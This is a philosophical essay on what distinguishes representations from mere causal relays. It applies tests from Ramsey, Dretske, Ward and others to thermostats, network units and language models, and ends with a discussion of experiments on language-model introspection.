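Gallistel's account also requires causal contact. Most animals have an internal clock that follows the day-night cycle and helps time their behaviour. A Somalian cavefish that evolved in darkness for millions of years has a clock that runs on a 47-hour cycle and no longer responds to daylight. By both Gallistel's and Dretske's standards, this clock does not represent the time of day.

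The plant *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight to face the coming sunrise, and keeps doing so for several days without sunlight. Its internal clock mirrors the daily cycle and guides the plant's behavior. Ramsey told Morgan that plant clocks might count as structural representations. Morgan agrees that they are representations but denies that they are mental, so he thinks structural representation, even when it works without input from what it represents, can't be what distinguishes minds.

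Facchin also finds that receptors can do whatever structural representations do, but concludes that both fail the challenge. He tests a stricter account by the philosopher Gładziejewski, which sets four conditions for a structural representation. It must share structure with its target, the system must use that shared structure to guide action, the representation must be able to work without causal contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect when the representation is wrong.

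Receptors probably do not exploit shared structure. A thermostat whose strip was shortest in mild weather, longer in hot weather and longest in cold would still work if each length were connected to the right furnace setting, so the order of the lengths doesn't matter. Facchin replies that order in time does matter, because if the room goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip must go through the matching states in that order or the furnace will get the wrong setting. But the strip will follow that order as long as it is in the right state at each moment, and nothing in the thermostat responds to the sequence itself, so the thermostat exploits structure only in a weak sense.

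Facchin's imaginary smoke alarm is a better case. Fires in its building also produce heavy fumes that stay near the floor after the flames are out, too low for a ceiling detector to sense. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the charge tracks the fumes without any contact with them. A timer and a heat sensor correct false alarms by switching the alarm off if the room never gets hot. The relations among the capacitor's states matter here, because more charge makes the alarm ring longer, as it should when there are more fumes. Facchin thinks the capacitor is obviously just a battery, even though it meets all four conditions.

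If Morgan or Facchin is right, Ramsey can no longer accept structural representations while rejecting receptors. If both kinds meet the job-description challenge, neuroscientists and connectionists gain because their detectors count as representations after all. But so do plant clocks and thermostats, and "cognition involves representations" becomes as uninformative as Ramsey feared. If both kinds fail, anti-representationalists gain more than Ramsey intended, because classical theories lose one of their two genuine kinds of representation. Facchin answers the objection that a test every candidate fails must be a bad test by pointing out that his argument leaves input-output representations untouched, so they may still pass.

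Ramsey could still distinguish relays from representations if he applied one standard consistently. Morgan points out that he faults receptors for playing no part in anything like learning or inference, yet counts the groove that steers a car as a representation, though the car infers nothing. If a structure can represent without supporting inference, the cricket's AN2 has as good a claim to be a representation as the groove. A stricter standard would count a structure as a representation only if the system uses it to work something out, as someone uses a family diagram to discover that two people are cousins. This standard is better for Ramsey because it excludes thermostats, capacitors and plant clocks. But he would have to give up the groove, and he could no longer assume that connectionist theories contain only relays, since a trained network might also use relations among its states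 to reach new conclusions.

### A curve detector in an image network

Suppose a unit in an image network responds to arcs that bend upwards. Such arcs appear in 5% of the image patches it receives, but in 70% of the patches that strongly activate it. The unit is a receptor, and it indicates arcs in Dretske's sense. Whether it represents them on his account depends on why training gave it these weights.

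Recording the arc unit's responses can't settle this. Morgan describes a network that Lehky and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units came to respond much like the edge and line detectors in the visual cortex. But Lehky and Sejnowski's analysis of what these units did in the network suggested that they extracted the curvature of surfaces rather than detected edges or lines. The arc unit might likewise owe its weights to something that often accompanies arcs, such as the shading on a round object. To find out, a researcher would have to trace where the unit's output goes and check which labels change when it is disabled.

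Suppose a researcher finds that a unit helps a network recognise wheels by detecting the arcs of their rims. On Dretske's account, the unit represents arcs, and Morgan would agree if sorting images counts as behaviour. On the organism-receptor proposal, it represents arcs only if we see the network as part of something with goals, such as a robot that fetches tyres. Ramsey would still consider the unit a relay between a pattern of pixels and the label "wheel".

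He would have more reason to reconsider if the network had a family of arc units, each for a different orientation, and used the relations among them. A later unit that only adds up their activations and responds to a high total is another receptor with more inputs. But if the network used the order of the orientations to work out how a shape would look after a quarter turn, the family would be doing the job of a diagram, even if each arc unit responded to exactly the same images as in a network that only added up the activations.

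## Tests for telling a representation from a mere cause

Recordings alone can't show whether the arc unit represents arcs, so philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed tests that depend on more than what activates a state. The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same two cases. One is the arc unit, which belongs to a network trained to label photographs and helps it recognise wheels. The other is a thermostat's strip, which bends as the temperature changes because its two metals expand by different amounts. When the room gets cold, the strip closes an electrical contact and starts the furnace. Ramsey treats the strip as an ordinary switch. If it passes a test, either the test is too weak to exclude relays or thermostats contain representations.

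### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language-processing network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. These criteria aren't specific to language, so they apply to both cases.

The strip meets all three. Its curvature carries information about the temperature of the room. The furnace uses this information, since bending the strip by hand can start the furnace even in a warm room. The strip can also be wrong, because a candle under the thermostat bends it as a warm room would, and the furnace then stays off while the room gets cold. This is an error only if the curvature is about the room and not about the metal itself, whose temperature it tracks perfectly. On Dretske's account, it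 is about the room because the designers installed the strip to control the room's temperature.

The arc unit carries information about arcs, and disabling it would show whether the network uses that information. Error is harder to establish for a hidden unit than for a label. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to identify misrepresentations. One is to assume a task. If a brain area that responds to faces also responds to electrical sockets that look like faces, its state might just mean "face or socket". But if its task is to find other people, the response to a socket is a mistake. The other is to start from an actual failure, such as a robot's hand closing on nothing, and look for the internal state that made the robot act as if an object were there. With the arc unit, one could look at photographs that the network wrongly labels "wheel" and check whether the unit was responsible.

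A system can also misuse an accurate state. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses, who reaches to one side of an object even though her visual system still has the information she needs to find it. Likewise, if an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, its metal strip will still bend correctly, but the furnace will heat a room that is already hot.

Information can also be useful for a task without being in a usable format. In another of Baker and colleagues' examples, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could identify it. Conversely, a simple probe can read an object's pose from the middle layers of a network trained only to categorise objects, although that task doesn't require pose. The strip meets these conditions too, because its information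 is useful, its format suits the switch, and the switch uses it.

### Four measurements

Neuroscientists usually build the case for a representation from many separate findings. In 2026, Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sorted these findings into four dimensions. They write *r* for the state, *s* for the feature it may represent, and *n* for any other feature. Three of the dimensions depend on entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about a variable:

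H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. H(x|y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains after we learn y. The mutual information, I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y), is the amount by which learning y reduces our uncertainty about x. The four dimensions are:

- **Sensitivity**, I(s; r) / H(s), is the share of our uncertainty about the feature that the state removes. At 1, we can read the feature from the state without error.
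- **Specificity**, I(s; r) / H(r), is the share of the state's variability that the feature explains.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n; r|s) / H(r|s), concerns the variability that remains in the state when the feature of interest is constant. It is 1 if the other feature explains none of this variability and 0 if it explains all of it.
- **Functionality** has no formula because it is a causal notion. A state is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it.

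High sensitivity to a feature is not enough to identify a representation of it. Pohl and colleagues point out that information about a feature can only stay the same or decrease along a causal chain, so the retina must be at least as sensitive to faces as the brain areas that get their information about faces from it. But those areas are more specific to faces and more invariant to things like lighting.

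Suppose a room is equally often at 16, 18, 20 and 22 °C, and the strip closes the contact at the two lower temperatures. The entropy of the temperature, H(s), is 2 bits, and the entropy of the contact's state, H(r), is 1 bit. Knowing whether the contact is closed removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature, so the strip's sensitivity is 0.5 and its specificity is 1. As before, arcs appear in 5% of the arc unit's image patches and in 70% of those that strongly activate it. If 2% of all patches strongly activate the unit, its sensitivity is about 0.16 and its specificity about 0.33, both lower than the strip's.

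The strip's invariance to sunlight depends on where the thermostat hangs. If only the air and occasional direct sunlight heat the strip, sunlight explains all the variability that remains at a given air temperature, so the invariance is 0 even if the sun rarely reaches the thermostat. In permanent shade, where the only remaining variability comes from slight mechanical jitter, the invariance is 1.

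Pohl and colleagues use apples to show why researchers need to consider correlated features. If red apples tend to be ripe, brain activity that depends only on colour will appear to represent ripeness. A better experiment would include apples that are green when ripe. Researchers can then calculate conditional sensitivity, I(s; r|n) / H(s|n), where s is ripeness, r is the brain activity and n is colour. This measures how informative the activity is about ripeness among apples of the same colour. Similarly, to test whether the arc unit responds to arcs or to the shading of round objects, a researcher could show it line drawings of arcs and, separately, shaded patches that contain no arc.

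This kind of check matters in real disputes. Some neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in a picture. But in one brain-imaging study that Pohl and colleagues discuss, the number that a region responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. The region may therefore represent a mixture of number and size.

The best evidence of functionality comes from changing the state while keeping the stimulus the same. In one experiment, electrically stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion made monkeys more likely to report seeing motion in that direction. Bending the thermostat's strip by hand tests functionality in the same way. The strip thus does well on all four dimensions, as long as the thermostat is out of direct sunlight.

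This doesn't refute Pohl and colleagues, who say they are systematising how neuroscientists study representations, not explaining what a representation is. Their measurements help show which feature a state tracks and whether later processes depend on it. One could exclude the thermostat because they define functionality in terms of "cognitive processes", and a furnace has none. But then the test would rely on the word "cognitive" to separate representations from mere causes, much as Rupert's conditions do.

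### Decoupling a state from its stimulus

People can think about a bagel when there isn't one in front of them. Many philosophers take this kind of independence, which they call decouplability, to be the mark of representation, but they disagree about what has to be independent of what. Ward lists six versions, and those of the philosophers Nico Orlandi, Tyler Burge and Kim Sterelny give different results for the two cases.

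Orlandi holds that representations guide performance and can occur when what they represent is absent. The second condition alone is easy to meet. The candle puts the strip in its warm-room state when the room is cold, and 30% of the patches that strongly activate the arc unit contain no arc. But Orlandi also wants the state to be independent of its causes in the stimulus. The strip fails this stricter test because the heat reaching the metal determines how far it bends. Read literally, the test would also exclude every hidden unit in a network that processes each photograph from scratch, since the pixels and the fixed weights together determine every activation.

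Burge's version concerns perceptual constancy. As a friend walks away, her image on your retina shrinks, but she doesn't seem to get smaller. Burge thinks perception begins with such capacities, and that states which merely reflect what is happening at the senses register information without representing anything. The strip has no such constancy, because it can't distinguish a warm room from a candle. The arc unit has some if it responds to arcs whether they are thick or thin, faint or dark. Pohl and colleagues' measure of invariance is one way to find out how much.

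Ward points out that this test requires deciding when two stimuli are different, which is difficult. An object seen from a millimetre farther away could count as a new stimulus, and then even very early sensory states would show constancy. By the same reasoning, so would the strip, because it bends equally for countless arrangements of air molecules at the same temperature. Burge doesn't offer constancy as an independent criterion of representation, because the definition of constancy already uses the notion of representation.

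Sterelny reserves the term "decoupled representation" for states that track something in the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. A belief that it is raining, for example, can lead someone to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or bring in the washing. The strip fails this test because its only function is to control the furnace. The arc unit does a little better if the network also uses it to recognise cups and bridges. Still, an engineer could give the strip more responses by connecting it to a fan and a window motor, without changing the strip itself, so Sterelny's test is largely about the systems that use a state.

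### Ward: triggers and directive representations

These versions of decouplability apply mainly to states that carry information about the world. Directive states shape what a system does, and Ward asks what makes such a state a representation. Everyday directive representations include blueprints and the painted footprints that show travellers where to stand in an airport body scanner.

Ward calls a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour a "trigger". Triggers are the counterpart of receptors, and Ward denies that they are representations. A directive representation must make a specific contribution to some outcome, which means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. It must also be able to bring about that outcome through different behaviours.

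Ward's main example is grasping. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movements, can make the monkey grasp an object. The movements it produces depend on where the hand starts, how slippery the object is and whether a finger is injured. Saying that the state represents grasping helps explain how the monkey succeeds under these varied conditions. The state would still count as a representation if it had always produced the same movement, as long as it would produce a different one if, for example, something blocked the arm's path.

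A motoneuron in the spinal cord, by contrast, can make a muscle contract in only one way. It fires, its endings release a chemical onto the muscle, and the muscle becomes more likely to contract. Saying that the motoneuron fired already explains its contribution, so Ward sees no reason to add that it represents the command "contract". The requirement of a specific contribution excludes other states. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they contribute to almost every action in the same way, so they don't represent throwing.

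One rival approach is based on the purposes of behaviour. On one reading, the philosopher Carolyn Price holds that a system has directive content if its movements serve different functions on different occasions, as when someone raises an arm to greet a friend or to keep the sun out of their eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium's tail can also serve different functions, such as finding food and escaping danger, however simple the bacterium's inner workings are.

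Another tradition, which began with David Lewis's work on signalling, seems to imply the opposite of Ward's view, because it counts a signal as a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way. Ward replies that these theorists assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. If a fixed response were enough to make something a representation, the heart would be commanding the blood to distribute oxygen.

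The hardest objection for Ward is again about counting. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many points, so someone could say it has many ways of causing a contraction. Ward considers two replies. One is that the purpose of an explanation determines which differences matter, but then a state would be a representation only relative to an explanation. The other is that two behaviours count as different only if the state's consumer treats them differently, which Ward admits could be circular.

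The strip also directs something, since it turns the furnace on, but it is a trigger because it has only one way of warming the room. But if the same contact started either a gas boiler or a heat pump, depending on the weather, the strip would warm the room in two ways. It would still fail Ward's other condition, because a contact that is either open or closed can't produce slightly more or less warmth. A strip that gradually opened a valve could meet that condition too.

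The arc unit raises the score for "wheel" through fixed connections, so it also looks like a trigger. A trained network might contain better candidates for representations, such as a state that makes a language model answer in French, since the model would need different words for each question.

| Test | Thermostat strip | Arc unit |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Passes | Passes |
| Later processes use it | Passes | Passes if disabling it changes the labels |
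| Can misrepresent | Passes if the designers' purpose settles its content | Depends on why training gave it its weights |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.5 and 1 | 0.16 and 0.33 |
| Invariance | Passes in the shade | Depends on the role of shading |
| Can occur without its target | Passes | Passes |
| Constancy | Fails, unless tiny differences count | Passes to some degree |
| Not tied to one behaviour | Fails | Passes weakly |
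| One outcome through different behaviours | Fails in an ordinary thermostat | Fails |

A mere relay can therefore pass any test that concerns only what a state correlates with, what it affects and whether it can go wrong. The tests that exclude the strip concern how flexibly a system responds to its surroundings or uses the state. They are closer to what Ramsey wants, but their results depend on how one counts stimuli and behaviours.

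### Do mediators predict as much?

According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey's argument about causal mediators is partly a response to Pohl and colleagues. The motion experiment illustrates the argument. If certain neurons represent leftward motion, stimulating them should make a monkey report leftward motion more often. But someone who regards the neurons as causal mediators would predict the same result, because on that view leftward motion excites the neurons, and their activity makes the monkey more likely to report "left".

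The stronger evidence that Krakauer and Ramsey ask for might concern how higher-level computations consume the state. The strip would fail this standard because its consumer is a switch. Some of the evidence that Pohl and colleagues cite comes closer. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, but they also fire spontaneously during sleep. Experimenters paired this spontaneous firing with rewarding brain stimulation. When the rats woke up and returned to the test area, they headed for the places that the cells normally respond to. The cells had fired while the rats were somewhere else, and the effect appeared later, when the rats went to the right place. One can still call the cells mediators, but to explain where the rats went, the cells must do much of what a map does.

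This result suggests comparing the two kinds of description by what they predict in new situations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) similarly argue that questions about computation and representation are best explored alongside generalisation and prediction. They base their account of how a system implements a computation on causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts what interventions do in a more detailed system. Attributing content helps if "these cells stand for that corner" leads researchers to expect behaviour that the mediator description gave them no reason to expect.

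Not everyone thinks scientists need a stricter standard. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed how researchers use the word "representation" and concluded that imprecise use can be useful because it lets different fields compare their work. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls this a "sad fate" for such an important concept.

### Observed or inferred?

Aizawa, in *The Evidence for Representations*, defends abduction as a different source of evidence. Scientists use abduction often, inferring an unobserved cause because it would explain what they observe. In 1948 Edward Tolman inferred from rats' behaviour in mazes that they had "cognitive maps". John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky did not report hippocampal cells that seemed to represent a rat's position until 1971. Behaviourists such as Skinner distrusted inferences to hidden inner causes, but Aizawa argues that Alan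 Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley relied on abduction in their Nobel Prize-winning work on how nerve cells fire.

This answers Skinner well, but it is weaker against Krakauer and Ramsey, who also accept unobserved inner causes. They disagree about whether to call those causes representations or mediators, and Aizawa says that abduction, as he understands it, is not a theory of how to choose between rival explanations. Tolman's case is still useful because his hypothesis was about how rats use what they have learned. It gave later researchers a reason to look for a map, not just cells that respond to places.

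Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini think that neuroscience no longer needs to infer representations, because experimenters routinely observe and manipulate them. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disagrees. Brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, and researchers use statistics and assumptions about the task to infer neural activity from those changes. An electrode in a single neuron measures the neuron's electrical activity more directly, and Drayson allows that this might count as observing the activity. But researchers still need a theory of what representations are before they can conclude that the activity is a representation.

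Thomson and Piccinini's own criteria illustrate the problem. A sensory representation must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must map systematically onto similar external conditions, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. The strip in a thermostat meets all three criteria if running a furnace counts as behaviour, so one could observe a representation by looking inside the thermostat. A motor representation must correlate with a future state of the body or the environment, belong to a range of signals that map systematically onto such states, and cause movements that bring them about. A motoneuron plausibly qualifies, since its firing precedes and causes contraction, and faster firing generally produces a stronger contraction. Yet Ward considers it a mere trigger, so Ward, Thomson and Piccinini could observe the same firing and disagree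 about whether it is a representation.

Manipulation doesn't remove the need for theory either. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experimenters can know electrons exist without a theory of them, because they can use electrons to change other things: "if you can spray them, they are real". Bence Nanay argues similarly for representations, citing experiments in which changing an object's position or size altered how people reached for it. Drayson objects that these experimenters manipulated the object, not a representation. Stimulating a monkey's neurons, as in the motion experiment, is closer to spraying electrons. But the result also fits the mediator description, so it shows that the neurons are real and have effects without showing that they have content.

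Drayson's argument is about brains, but artificial networks make it stronger. A researcher can read every activation in a network exactly, change any of them and rerun the same input. She can know everything about the arc unit's activations and effects and still disagree with a colleague about whether it represents arcs.

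## Causal mediators in language models

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a hidden state for each token in each layer. Researchers can copy, swap or delete these states to find out which ones an answer depends on. Probing can't show this. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and recovering the word from the ripples, which would be no evidence that the pond represents the word.

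### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on an output passes through a component between them, called the mediator. Suppose an input x affects an output y both directly and through a mediator m:

- m = 2x
- y = 3m + x

Raising x from 0 to 1 raises m from 0 to 2, and y from 0 to 7. Three quantities describe this change:

- The **total effect** is the whole change in the output, which is 7.
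- The **indirect effect** is the change when x stays at 0 but m takes the value it would have if x were 1. The output is then 3 × 2 + 0, so the indirect effect is 6.
- The **direct effect** is the change when x rises to 1 but m stays at 0. The output is then 3 × 0 + 1, so the direct effect is 1.

In a linear system like this one, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Neural networks are not linear, so in them the two effects can add up to something else. If y were m × x, the total effect would be 2, but the direct and indirect effects would both be 0, because changing only one factor leaves the product at zero. A component can therefore be essential to a result and still have no indirect effect by this measure.

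Activation patching measures indirect effects in real networks. In the edge network, patching h₁ from the bright-left image into the run on a grey image had the same effect as replacing the whole image, so h₁ mediates all of that effect.

The same calculation applies to a gun. Let x be 1 if a finger pulls on the trigger and 0 otherwise, let m be 1 if the trigger moves, and let y be 1 if a bullet leaves the barrel. The total effect of pulling is 1, the indirect effect through the trigger is 1, and the direct effect is 0. The trigger mediates the entire effect but represents nothing, so a large indirect effect does not by itself show that a component has content.

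### Choosing a mediator

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) classifies research on language models by what each study treats as the mediator. The mediator can be a single neuron, a layer's whole hidden state, a direction in activation space, or an attention head, which gathers information from other tokens and adds it to the hidden state of the current one.

A good mediator, on their account, balances sparsity (using as little of the network as possible), generality (covering a wide range of inputs), selectivity (explaining little besides the behaviour in question), and faithfulness (accurately reflecting what the network does). These goals conflict. For example, treating the entire network as one mediator would be perfectly faithful but would explain nothing.

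Mueller and colleagues open their survey by asking what a model's computations represent, although none of the four criteria mentions content. They ask whether a model's refusal of a request was mediated by a concept of toxicity or by something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Mediation analysis can help if the researcher uses inputs that separate the two, such as insults that name no group and harmless questions that name one. The result would show which property the mediator tracks. This would answer the content question if we assume that the mediator has content, but it would leave Ramsey's status question open.

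The results also depend heavily on how the researcher changes the mediator. Setting it to zero, adding noise and copying a value from another input can identify different components. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers state exactly which causal quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which other explanations the evidence leaves open.

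*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests what an attention head's output represents by copying it from one prompt's run into another's. Each prompt lists two pairs of items and then repeats one item, as in "Ann tea, Bob milk, Ann", where the right answer is "tea". The second prompt reverses the pairs, "Bob milk, Ann tea, Ann", and the answer is still "tea". After the head's output is copied from the first run into the second, the network should still answer "tea" if the head carries that word, but should answer "milk" if the head carries something like "first pair", because milk is in the first pair of the second prompt. Two heads in the first layer accounted for most of this switch to the wrong answer. The finding goes beyond mediation because neither prompt would produce "milk" on its own, and one predicts that error by supposing that the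 heads' output stands for a place in the list.

### One state with many uses

An internal state can act like a trigger, which has one effect, or like a map, which can be used for many purposes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for map-like states in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the hidden state that most raises the chance, averaged over many texts, that the model will produce that word now or later. They could then swap two words' directions and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

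In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work simply because the "ant" direction contained some "6".

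In another experiment, the researchers tested the same swap on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. They ran 192 trials, covering sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The matching answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active.

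If we regard the state as a mediator, we can describe all this with a list: the state leads to "Beijing" after "capital", to "Asia" after "continent", and so on. We can replace the list with the single claim that the state stands for China, which also lets us predict the next entry, such as the answer to a question about currency. Krakauer and Ramsey's argument requires this kind of extra prediction, but the method supports it only partly because it fails on almost half the trials even at its best.

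The results also bear on input-output representation, a notion Ramsey accepts. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order at successively later layers, and patching experiments confirmed that the computation depended on those layers. This looks much like Ramsey's own example of multiplication by repeated addition. However, swaps between number words were among the least successful, which weakens the evidence because the real vehicles for small numbers may be elsewhere in the hidden state.

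A Spanish passage shows why one must also name the consumer. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made the model call the passage French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the continuation did not depend on the "Spanish" direction, even though that direction was active in both cases. "The model represents the passage as Spanish" may therefore be true of the state that guides its answers about the passage without describing what guides its writing.

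### Can a model report its own states?

If a model could report on its hidden states, it might contain representations of its own representations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this ability by telling models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their activations and asking whether they noticed one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as "bread". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Anthropic's production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

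Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not establish introspection in a strong sense, which requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not support. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". Singh et al. acknowledge that the researchers they criticise defined introspection functionally and did not claim to have shown it in this strong sense.

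An example in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the first requirement. After writing a sentence, a language model can identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But another model can identify it equally well from the same prompt and sentence, so the first model doesn't need access to its own workings to succeed.

### Classifiers that see only the input

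Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, who gave a model sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They labelled each sentence according to the model's own hidden state, using either a probe trained to detect wrongdoing or a principal component, a direction along which the hidden states vary a great deal. After seeing some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences much better than chance.

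A model could predict the wrongdoing probe's labels without consulting its hidden states, because the labels largely follow the meaning of the sentences. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the probe on shuffled labels, which produced a direction unrelated to wrongdoing. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before processing them in context. These classifiers did as well as the model or better.

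Singh and colleagues did the same with experiments by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris but be given a text that says it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues scored how strongly the model's hidden states favoured each answer, sorted the scores into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no indication of a conflict.

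| Accuracy in predicting the group | Language model | Input-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers show that the tasks can be solved without introspection, but they don't show that the models solved them that way. The test with shuffled labels is also demanding. A person who can report being hungry might be unable to report an arbitrary combination of the activity of a million neurons.

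### The gaslight condition

Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem because the injection leaves the text unchanged. But Singh and colleagues object that "my activations were tampered with" and "my current state is unusual" were always true together in Lindsey's trials, so correct answers could not show which one the model was responding to.

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition to test whether models detect tampering with their activations or anything unusual. They left the activations unchanged but put a strange text before the question, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to mention it in every response. A model should not report an injected thought in this condition if it detects only tampering, but it might if it detects anything unusual. The table gives the share of trials on which three models reported an injection when they could otherwise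 only say that nothing had happened.

| Model | Nothing changed | Concept injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often for a strange prompt as for a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern but also falsely reported injections in response to gaslight prompts.

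These errors are not decisive on their own, because a model that detected the strange text but could only answer "injected" or "nothing" might reasonably answer "injected". Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, and the models still failed to separate the conditions reliably. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 40.2% of real injections "injected" and 37.6% "prompt manipulation". It labelled only 17.3% of gaslight trials "injected", so its answers were somewhat sensitive to the difference. This model was also best at detecting injections in layer 2, close to the input, where they may be harder to distinguish from unusual text. Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network.

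### A relay that reports on itself

Passing the three-way test would not satisfy Singh and colleagues' second requirement. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden-state vector exceeds some threshold. If injections make the vector longer, the rule will report them reliably, but nothing in it has to represent the hidden state as a hidden state. Singh and colleagues connect this to Ramsey's challenge and compare the rule to a thermostat's strip, which can track the temperature without standing in for it. Similarly, a feature can trigger a true sentence about the model without representing anything about the model.

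Reading hidden states is not enough for introspection either, since every computation in a language model does that. A model that classifies a film review as positive reads its own hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues compare real introspection to "reflection" in programming, where a program can use its own values and also obtain descriptions of them and act on those descriptions.

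Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of stronger evidence that a state represents "my processing is abnormal". The state should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processes should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to express less confidence. It should also track the abnormality itself, not just a cue such as vector length. Researchers could check this by making long vectors without an injection and by injecting concepts without lengthening the vector. Singh and colleagues admit that none of this is a definitive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

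They apply Ramsey's challenge selectively. They ask what makes a state a representation of the model's own processing, but assume that the model has "first-order" representations of things like bread or wrongdoing. Ramsey would also ask what makes those first-order states representations. Someone who thinks they are only relays can conclude, without the gaslight condition, that the model has no representations of its representations.

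### The defence of model introspection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They adopt Lindsey's criteria, which require that the report be accurate, depend on the internal state it describes, not rely on reading the model's own output, and not simply translate the state into words. On this view, a model whose report of an internal change meets these criteria has introspected, even if it cannot identify how the change came about.

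The researchers also tested whether models could locate an injected concept, not just detect it. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, without changing the text, and asked the model which token they had changed, if any. Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time. Gemma 3 12B averaged 66%, Qwen 3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, on concepts chosen because the models had located them well in earlier trials. Accuracy was low when the researchers instead wrote the concept words into the text, so unusual words alone don't explain the result.

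Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two sets of attention heads. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads affect which position it reports. When the researchers combined the gates' outputs from an injection at one position with the routers' outputs from an injection at another, the answers matched the routers' position on 38–40% of trials and the gates' position on 3–5%. This is good evidence that the reports depend on specific internal changes. But Ramsey could still call the heads relays, since a fire panel with ten smoke detectors and a master switch also reports whether there is a fire and where.

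Another defence is that injections do not just push models towards saying yes. Lindsey found that injecting the same concepts did not produce more yeses to unrelated questions. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found features that promote the answer "no" by default, and features in earlier layers that respond to injections and suppress the "no" features. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concept vectors and its exact opposite both triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction. The mechanism is more elaborate than a bias towards "yes", but it is also what one would expect of a general anomaly detector, which is how Singh and colleagues interpret the behaviour.

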